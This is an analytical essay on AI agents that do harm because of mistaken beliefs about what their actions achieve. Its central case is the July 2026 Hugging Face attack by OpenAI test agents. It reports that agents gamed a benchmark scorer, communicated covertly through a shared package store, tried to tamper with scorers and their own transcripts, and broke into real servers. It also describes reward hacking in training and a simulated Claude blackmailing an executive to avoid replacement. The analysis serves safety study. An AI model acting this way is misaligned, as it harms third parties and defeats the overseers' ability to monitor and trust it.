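# Harmful AI agent actions that rest on mistaken causal beliefs

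## AI agents, goals and the idea of scheming

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main aim was to learn how to get round a check on their work, but that OpenAI was not running that check.

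Most writing about dangerous AI describes agents that do harm because it advances their goals, rather than agents that mistakenly believe it will. Comparing the two kinds requires some vocabulary, much of it from building and testing agents.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a program, the harness, that carries out some of that text as commands. A run starts with an instruction. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to take an action such as running a command, opening a page or sending an email. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) listed the usual tools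 in the company's research environment: a shell for typing commands, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer.

The model's reasoning text is called its chain of thought, and the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the transcript. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a simulated run that shows how these alternate. Claude Sonnet 3.6 managed a fictional company's email, taking in screenshots and moving a virtual mouse. It opened a thread about its own replacement and wrote in its chain of thought that the new system conflicted with its assigned goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It inferred from another email that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. It then listed five options with their pros and cons, chose a veiled threat, wrote the message and clicked send.

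Because the reasoning comes before the action, it gives investigators some evidence of what the agent expected the action to do. This evidence is imperfect, since a model may not write down everything that drives its choice. Wijk and colleagues also had too much of it to read themselves. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so they relied on other AI agents for much of the reading and sometimes caught those agents' errors only late.

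### Benchmarks, scorers and flags

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what a model can do. The scorer is the program or model that decides whether an agent has passed a task. A convenient way to score hacking skill is to check whether the agent has obtained a secret. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organiser puts a string, called the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. Anyone who submits the right string has presumably broken in.

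The agents of July 2026 were working on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that borrows this device. It contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to develop that input into an attack that runs code with unauthorized privileges. A freshly generated flag is stored where only such an attack can reach it.

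To pass, an agent must capture the flag and then satisfy a judge, which is also an AI agent. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the flaw in question. An agent fails if it exploited an easier flaw instead or reproduced an already published attack. The July agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected to face this judge.

The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, running Claude Mythos Preview, solved only 157 of the 898 tasks within a two-hour limit and with the standard defences switched off. Its successful runs took an average of 55 minutes and about 225 calls to the model. An agent that gets stuck therefore has many steps in which to look for another way to pass.

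### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI found a small example when it reviewed the training of the models behind the July attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent noticed a weakness in the setup that let it write files into the place where the hidden copy was stored. It used this to access the program and pasted the program into its submission. The agent was right about what would score well. The submission earned a reward, so training reinforced the trick.

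The boundary of the concept is hard to draw during training because, as OpenAI pointed out, developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. The underlying problem is older than language models. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a chess robot that keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its designers define success as making that count as large as possible, the robot can simply raise the count without playing chess.

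### Goals and instrumental actions

An instrumental action is one that an agent takes because it expects the action to help reach a goal, not for its own sake. Another agent in OpenAI's training runs had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and discovered that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine). It overwrote a system file to give itself the same privileges, then changed the time. Gaining root privileges was an instrumental action because the agent did it only to change the time.

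Whether such a system really has a goal is open to dispute. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a forum essay sceptical of the standard takeover arguments, illustrates a modest sense of "goal" with a laboratory rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever when it hears a note. An experimenter then moves the rat six steps away from the lever. An observer who expects it to walk six steps and press the lever, rather than walk three and paw the air, is treating it as having a goal. This is justified if it predicts the rat's behaviour better than a list of movements does. It works for systems that are coherent, meaning that their parts push towards the same end in a given setting, and flexible, meaning that they can get round obstacles. By this standard, the agent with the timestamp had a goal, whether or not it was conscious or had feelings.

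The classic argument about AI risk concerns what agents will do in pursuit of their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain drives, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the case for self-protection: a machine can't play chess when it is off, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

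Behind the argument stands the standard economic model of rational choice. An agent in this model picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is the value that the agent places on an outcome, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action. Suppose a chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. It thinks it has a 10% chance of staying on if it does nothing and a 60% chance if it blocks the switch. Doing nothing is then worth 100 expected games and blocking the switch is worth 600. Blocking the switch also has the higher expected value for almost any other goal that takes time, unless the agent also values something that blocking would damage. The result therefore hardly depends on U, but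 it does depend on P, which is the agent's own estimate, so a robot that wrongly believes the switch is connected will still block it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for those resources.

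Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that matter when an agent's beliefs are in doubt. The thesis predicts which intermediate goals an agent will pursue, but not its specific actions. It is more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise which means actually serve their ends. In a footnote, Bostrom also allowed that an agent might think it was living in a computer simulation, in which case its instrumental reasons could depend on what sort of simulation it believed it was in.

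### Scheming and the competent adversary

Concealment can be an instrumental action too. Many AIs might pretend to be better motivated than they are, and some of those might understand how their training works and deliberately aim for whatever it rewards. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) reserved the word "schemer" for an AI that does this as part of a strategy for gaining power later, either for itself or for other AIs.

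The worry is that many different goals would make scheming worthwhile, and that a schemer would behave well on the tests meant to expose it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used baseline methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level and aware of its situation, on long and varied real-world tasks. Scheming now commonly has a broader sense, which is covertly and competently pursuing goals the developers did not intend, including hiding this until it is safe to act.

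In the usual story, a schemer needs accurate beliefs. It has to know that it is in training, predict how its trainers will respond to its actions, and judge when it could act and get away with it. Carlsmith included a short section on models that scheme because they falsely believe scheming is a good strategy, but classed it with the "non-classic" stories.

The schemer is one example of a threat model, a description of what might cause harm, what it can do, and how the harm would happen. Engineers use threat models to decide what their defences must withstand. AI safety researchers have often modelled the threat as a competent adversary, partly because that is the worst case. A safeguard that can stop an agent that understands it and is trying to defeat it should also stop a clumsier agent. Developers follow similar logic when they prepare for human attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI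 Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, proposes giving the testers who play the attacker extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

A competent adversary is also easier to anticipate. Researchers who know its goal and circumstances can ask what its best plan would be and prepare for that plan. To do the same for an agent with false beliefs, they would also need to know what those beliefs are.

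Shah and colleagues distinguished misalignment from mistakes. They defined misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and labelled the driver of this risk "the AI is an adversary". In a mistake, the AI does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They left mistakes out of scope because they thought that testing and other ordinary safety engineering can reduce the risk drastically when there is no adversary. They also judged severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Their proposals against misalignment included treating the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. They added that the categories can overlap and do not cover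 everything.

Their distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on whether the AI knows that it is doing harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so it counts as misalignment under this distinction. But the agents were also mistaken about the check they were trying to defeat. The classic arguments deal at length with agents that are willing to do harm and understand what it will achieve. What changes if a harmful agent is wrong about what its action will achieve?

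## What it means to act harmfully on a false causal belief

An agent acts harmfully on a false causal belief when it chooses a harmful action because it mistakenly expects the action to serve its goal better than any harmless option. The belief is causal because it concerns the action's effects. People make the same mistake. A burglar may break into a house to steal a painting that the owner sold last year, and a student may bribe an examiner to pass a paper that has already passed.

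### The definition

Let *a* be the harmful action and *b* the harmless option that the agent rates highest. The agent acts on a false causal belief if the first of these statements is its reason for choosing *a*, and the second is also true:

E(*G* | *a*, *M*) − E(*G* | *b*, *M*) > 0

E(*G* | *a*, *T*) − E(*G* | *b*, *T*) ≤ 0

*G* measures how fully the agent achieves its goal, and E is the expected value of *G*. On a pass-or-fail task, *G* is 1 or 0, so E is the probability of passing. The vertical bar means "if the agent does". *M* is the agent's model of what causes what, and how probably, and *T* is a correct model of the same situation. The first difference is the perceived advantage of the harmful action, and the second is its real advantage.

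Philosophers of action generally accept that a belief can explain an action without being true. Donald Davidson held that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. If someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it, the belief explains the flipping even if the bulb is dead. Davidson added that the attitude and the belief must cause the action, since a person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. The definition therefore excludes an agent that offers a false belief as a pretext for something it would have done anyway.

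Explaining an action is different from showing that it made sense. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, thinking the petrol is gin. The belief explains the action, which is rational given that belief, but Williams concluded that the drinker only thinks there is a reason to drink the mixture. Some philosophers reply that what people have reason to do also depends on what they are in a position to know. The definition can leave that dispute open because its second line concerns only whether the action would have worked.

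### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has used a forbidden method to get the answer to a task. If it submits the answer, it will pass unless the evaluators check its transcript and reject the answer. The agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they will. Before submitting, it could attack another company's servers to learn how the check works. It thinks the attack has a 0.2 chance of revealing a way to avoid the check and a 0.05 chance of ending its run before it can submit anything.

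There is no check, but the agent believes there is a 90% chance of one, so it expects a 10% chance of passing if it submits at once. To pass by attacking first, it must avoid losing its run (0.95) and then either find no check (0.1) or get around one (0.9 × 0.2). It therefore estimates its chance of passing this way at 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.18), or 26.6%.

| | Submit at once | Attack first | Advantage of attacking |
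|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | 10% | 26.6% | +16.6 points |
| True model | 100% | 95% | −5 points |

The agent's arithmetic is correct. If the check had existed and the other estimates were right, attacking would have raised its chance of passing from 0% to 19%. The agent doesn't need to be confident that the check exists. If *p* is the probability it gives to the check, attacking looks better whenever 0.95 × (1 − *p* + 0.2*p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true for any *p* above about 0.21. An agent that thought the check unlikely could still see an advantage in attacking, because if there is no check, an attack lowers its chance of passing by only 5 percentage points.

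### Futile actions, needless actions and mistaken situations

The attack in the example is needless because the obstacle it is meant to remove does not exist, and the agent could have passed without attacking. An action is futile if it would not have achieved its goal. The attack would be futile if the check did exist but nothing on the company's servers would help anyone get around it. The agent would then fail whether or not it attacked, so the real advantage of attacking would be zero.

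The difference matters when someone corrects the agent. An agent that learns there is no check can submit its answer and pass, whereas one that learns the servers hold nothing useful still cannot pass, so it has a motive to look for another target.

Both errors concern means and ends. An agent can also have a false situational belief, a mistake about what it is acting on, such as taking a real server for a practice copy. Its plan may still be sound, since the same attack may work on both machines, but the agent is wrong about who will be hurt. Such an action meets the definition only if the mistake also makes the plan unsound.

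In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. This was a situational mistake about permission. If the flag was on the exercise's own machine, the attack was also futile, because access to the company's systems could not have produced the flag.

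### Honest error, carelessness and motivated reasoning

An agent can form a false belief through no fault of its own. If it has read a benchmark's published description, and that description includes a judge that reads transcripts, it has good reason to expect the judge even if the evaluators left it out. An agent is careless if it could easily check its belief but doesn't, for example if it never asks whether the company it is attacking has agreed to take part.

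Anthropic uses the term biased reasoning for motivated reasoning, which it defines as selectively interpreting evidence in ways that favour justifying one's actions. The agent's wish to act helps produce the belief, so a correction may not last. If someone removes one piece of evidence for the convenient conclusion, the agent may find another. Determining whether the Claude models did this requires examining the record of those incidents. One test is to give the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model with no task at stake. If the copy reaches a different conclusion, the task probably distorted the first reading.

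Criminal law draws a related line between recklessness and negligence. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. By this standard, an agent is reckless if it writes that the servers may be real and carries on, and at most negligent if the possibility never occurs to it. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely, for a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, so its usage covers both agents.

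Motivated reasoning fits neither category well. An agent that has argued itself out of seeing a risk is no longer aware of it, but it also differs from an agent that simply failed to notice. Drunkenness raises a similar problem in law. As *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) explains, courts mostly treat a negligent defendant who got drunk voluntarily as reckless, even though a drunk person may be unaware of the risk at the time. On this principle, people who caused their own ignorance have less of an excuse. The parallel with AI is imperfect because the drinker chose to drink, whereas a model's bias may come from its training.

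### Willingness to harm and accuracy of belief

The definition does not include how much the agent minds doing harm. A simple way to add this is to suppose that the agent takes the harmful action only if

perceived advantage > *w* × *H*

*H* is how much harm the agent expects the action to do. The weight *w* is the chance of success the agent would give up to avoid one unit of harm, so an agent with a low *w* is more willing to do harm.

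Suppose an attack on a real company does one unit of harm. With the perceived advantage of 0.166 from the worked example, an agent with a *w* of 0.1 attacks and an agent with a *w* of 0.5 refuses. If the second agent becomes 90% sure that the company's servers are a simulation, the harm it expects falls to 0.1 units. The right-hand side then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so it attacks too. Because the servers are real, both agents do one unit of harm, although the second expected to do only 0.1.

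Willingness and accuracy can therefore vary separately:

| | Accurate beliefs | Mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to do harm | Does harm knowingly and gains from it, like the schemer of the classic arguments | Does harm knowingly and gains nothing, as when it attacks a company to beat a check that does not exist |
| Unwilling to do harm | Declines to attack | Does harm unknowingly, as when it attacks a real server that it takes for a simulation |

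The table simplifies, because an agent can be right about whether its plan will work and wrong about whom it will hurt, or the reverse. But it includes a cell for agents who knowingly do wrong while acting on a mistaken causal belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives a human example, Galahad, who is engaged in a pointless activity that he wrongly sees as an effective means to indefensible ends. The July agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated belong in the same cell.

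Anthropic has treated the two dimensions as separate problems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it attributed its models' intrusions partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions. It had already seen signs of this willingness when testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive.

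Correcting the false belief affects the two kinds of agent differently. An unwilling agent accepted the attack because it thought the server wasn't real, so it no longer finds the attack acceptable once it learns otherwise. A willing agent that learns there is no check loses its reason for this attack, but it remains dangerous wherever a check does exist.

### Attempts that could not succeed

Criminal law can hold people guilty for attempting plans that could never have worked. Under the United Kingdom's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it is guilty of an attempt, even if the facts made the offence impossible. A court judges the person's intention by the facts as they believed them to be. A thief who reaches into an empty pocket for a wallet has therefore attempted theft.

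American law has moved the same way. The test in the *Model Penal Code* is whether the conduct would be a crime if the circumstances were as the person believed, and Hawaii's statute uses almost the same words. In *Com. v. Henley*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said this wording abandons the old defence of legal impossibility. The rule is based on the idea that a person's state of mind is the best guide to how dangerous that person is, since a thief who finds one pocket empty can still steal from the next.

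That reasoning also applies to a willing agent whose attack was needless or futile, except that in an impossible attempt the crime itself does not happen. An agent that breaks into a company to defeat a check that does not exist is more like a burglar who opens a safe and finds it empty. It has still broken in, and only its further purpose is something it cannot achieve.

Judging an agent by the facts as it believed them can also work in its favour. An agent that sincerely believed its target was a simulation did not mean to harm anyone. It may still be at fault if it ignored a risk it had noticed or missed one it should have noticed.

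### Intention in a causal model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives these ideas about intention a mathematical form. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow and would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

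The formal version uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of chance events, a decision and the agent's utility, together with functions that specify how each chance event and the utility depend on what comes before, and probabilities for the background conditions. Let *π* be what the agent does, *π′* an alternative and *Y* a set of outcomes. The main condition for intending *Y* is

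E(*U* | *π*) ≤ E(*U* | *π′*, with *Y* held at the values it would have under *π*)

*U* is the agent's utility. The definition holds *Y* fixed only in the background conditions where the agent meant to bring it about. It also requires the smallest set of outcomes and background conditions that satisfies the rest of the definition, which excludes side effects.

In the invented example, the agent expects the attack to get the answer past a check in 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 17.1%, of cases. Adding those successes to the alternative of submitting at once raises its chance of passing from 10% to 27.1%. That is at least as good as the attack's 26.6%, so getting past the check was the agent's reason for attacking. This holds even though there was no check, because the calculation uses only the agent's model. Ward and colleagues wanted this result. They adopted a list of requirements by the legal scholar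 Hal Ashton, one of which is that intent must not depend on success.

Outside observers usually cannot inspect an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues offered a second definition based on behaviour. An observer changes the real environment to guarantee an outcome, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They proved that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses the best policy after every such change, and it must depart from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

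An agent with a false belief of the kind defined here is not robustly optimal, so the proof does not cover it. In the worked example, the agent attacks even when there is no check in place and getting past it is therefore guaranteed. An observer who trusted the behavioural test would wrongly conclude that the agent did not care about the check, although the agent attacked only to get past it.

The remedy is to change the agent's beliefs rather than the world. In a belief-correction test, an experimenter tells the agent that there is no check, or edits the evidence it has seen, and then reruns the agent to see whether the harmful action stops.

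Even then, the result may have two explanations. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, it refused. Perhaps GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for, and the extra sentence corrected its belief. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The experiment could not show whether GPT-4's beliefs or its priorities had changed.

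### Failures that look similar

In a slip, the agent does something that its own reasoning did not recommend. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls a tool that sends Daniel $30 instead. If the agent simply picked the wrong tool, it slipped. If it had misread the documentation and concluded that this tool sends requests, it acted on a false means-end belief. In another of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets without asking. That agent may know how to pay a ticket but be mistaken about what the user wanted.

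A slip can even achieve what the agent wanted. Ward and colleagues retold an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis had set out to kill his uncle, but none of his beliefs gave him a reason to run over that pedestrian.

An experimenter can distinguish a false belief from random error by restarting the agent many times from the same point. A settled false belief should lead to much the same mistake in most of the runs, while random errors vary from run to run.

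An agent may also fail to see that its action is harmful. The power-grid agent in the example by Shah and colleagues may be right about everything that bears on its goal and still not see the harm. Davidson made a similar point with the example of a person who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. The same movement of the hand is intentional when described as turning on the light but unintentional when described as alerting the prowler.

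However, someone can knowingly cause harm without intending it. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car, because destroying it is not part of his reason for lighting the fire. Similarly, an AI agent could attack a company without intending, in this technical sense, to harm it, and still knowingly do wrong.

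Finally, an agent may have learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It did this even when the coin was directly in front of it, which suggests that it was never pursuing the coin, rather than that it had a false belief about where coins are. An agent trained with coins in many different places did go for them.

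For this reason, *G* in the definition has to be the agent's actual goal. If *G* were the goal its developers intended, every agent with the wrong goal would seem to have false beliefs.

### Whether language models have beliefs

All this assumes that an AI model can believe something. Murray Shanahan has warned against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "knows", because they invite people to imagine a human mind, and Ward and colleagues discussed his warning. The definition can use a weaker sense of belief. As with goals, an observer can ask whether ascribing a belief to the system helps to predict what it will do.

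A language model sometimes responds to new information the way a person who believed it would. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When Ward and colleagues added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. They also cite Richens and Everitt's mathematical proof that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models meet this condition. The result is also least helpful where an agent fails, because good performance is the basis for inferring that the agent has an accurate model.

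A belief should also predict more than the one action it is supposed to explain. An agent that believes that evaluators check its transcript should be careful about what the transcript contains, and less careful if it hears that they have dropped the check. An agent that calls the internet a simulation at one step and relies on it being real at the next may have no settled belief about whether it is real. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a similar problem with goals. A parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it, but much of the ant's other behaviour serves its own survival, so no single goal predicts everything it does.

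A model's statements about its beliefs are evidence, but they are not conclusive. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had also edited the evidence in the transcripts to see whether the models' actions changed, and examined their internal activity. If these methods give conflicting results, the better account of *M* is the one that predicts how the agent's choices change with its evidence, regardless of what its chain of thought contains.

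### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a risky action that was reasonable on the evidence but failed. Ward and colleagues, following Ashton, described a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates and the patient dies. If the true model *T* included every detail of the patient's brain, the operation might have had no chance of success under it, but by that standard almost every losing bet would rest on a false belief.

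A better rule is to let *T* contain the frequencies that would appear over many repetitions of the same set-up. If the operation saves one such patient in five, and the robot thought so, then the perceived and real advantages were both 20 points and the robot was unlucky. The same goes for an attack that works one time in five. The missing transcript check is different, because no number of repetitions would produce a check that the evaluators had not switched on. An agent that expected the check was mistaken, even if it had good reasons to expect it. Developers can often apply this rule directly, because a software agent, unlike an operation, can be rerun.

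A second difficulty is the agent that attacks as a precaution. Suppose the agent in the worked example gives the check a probability of only 0.25. It correctly thinks that there is probably no check, but it estimates a 75% chance of passing if it submits at once and a 76% chance if it attacks first. The attack meets both conditions of the definition, although "inaccurate" describes the agent's estimate better than "false". The agent's willingness to do harm explains most of the attack, since it would attack a company to raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. Reassurance would have to bring its estimate of the probability of a check below about 0.21 to remove that advantage.

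In the third case, the agent has more than one reason to act. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she could have only one of these. An agent might similarly attack a company both to defeat an imaginary check and to steal solutions that really would help it. If the solutions alone made the attack better for its goal than any harmless option, the attack had a real advantage and falls outside the definition, even though one of the agent's reasons was false. If they did not, the false belief made the difference and the definition applies. A belief-correction test can help distinguish these possibilities because it removes the false reason and leaves the other. But if the agent attacks again after the correction, the experimenter still has to find out whether the second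 reason was enough or whether the agent had never relied on the belief it stated.

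## The Hugging Face attack: defeating a check that did not exist

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on three beliefs. They thought they could not complete their tasks in the permitted way, which was probably true in most cases. They thought they could produce the correct answers anyway, which was true. They also thought a judge would read their transcripts and reject those answers, but there was no judge.

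The fullest account of their reasoning comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the evidence dates from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19.

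### Impossible tasks, obtainable answers

On July 7 OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests and soon had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

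Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. An attacker cannot turn every real flaw into a working attack, and Wang and colleagues did not have a solution to every ExploitGym task. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures may be right, because an agent can sometimes capture a flag through a different flaw, and a scorer that checks only the flag would count that as a success. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

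One agent, which took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, worked out that the specified flaw could never yield the flag, because the program discards the output that the flaw affects. It had also noticed that many agents were using the same copy of Artifactory, a store of software packages from which they could install tools, and that it could leave text there for them. Late on July 8 it posted a request for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and that training had reinforced this kind of unofficial communication in the research model.

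Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how the benchmark generates its flags. Another agent captured its own flag and confirmed that the suggested method produced the same string. In a summary of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agents had developed this universal cheat within four hours. From then on, any agent on the board could produce the correct flag for its task without attacking anything.

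### A false belief with good evidence behind it

The agents held back their flags because they expected a second check. Their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw. The judge in the ExploitGym paper applied the same rule, and the paper's results would also have worried an agent with a generated flag. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. Wang and colleagues also found that one of their AI judges agreed with human experts on all 58 transcripts they compared.

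As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran the benchmark without this judge, so agents could have got a perfect score by submitting their generated flags. OpenAI did not discuss this in its own report. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents held a false but understandable belief, since nothing they saw showed that the judge was missing.

The agents then guessed that the judge would look for the first place the flag appeared in a transcript. On that theory, an agent that had seen its generated flag would fail even if it later captured the flag honestly. They called such an agent "poisoned".

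### What the belief set in motion

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived on the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and said that the board could already generate flags, but that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. The new agent was itself poisoned. It began looking for ways to make a generated flag look legitimate and to hide that it had seen one.

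It did this by sending other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

Some agents tried to replace their target programs with versions that had a flaw they could use, while others tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could interfere with it. Agents also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain small tests of such methods. Wijk and colleagues believe that these projects made up most of the board's activity between the evening of July 9 and the start of the Hugging Face attack. All of this work was needless in the sense defined earlier. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents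 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

The attack began as a search for clues. On July 9 PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and it asked the board whether anyone had credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data unrelated to its request. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers.

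About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the attack until July 20.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Most had several reasons for joining.

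| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

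About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. These numbers are rough because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the classifications and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable.

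OpenAI described the motive differently, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR and Redwood Research disputed this common account in a statement to a reporter, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They said that the agents could already generate the answer to any task when they attacked, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer.

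This disagreement is less important to the question of false belief, because both leading motives depended on the agent's mistaken expectation that a judge would check how it had obtained the flag. Without that expectation, an agent that could generate its flag did not need anyone else's solution.

The broader motives depended on it less directly. Many agents wanted access or credentials without a definite plan for using them, much as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and then coordinated much of the attack, reasoned that the company might hold logs of earlier attempts at the agent's task, and that these might contain something new even if every attempt had failed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

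### Mistakes built on the first mistake

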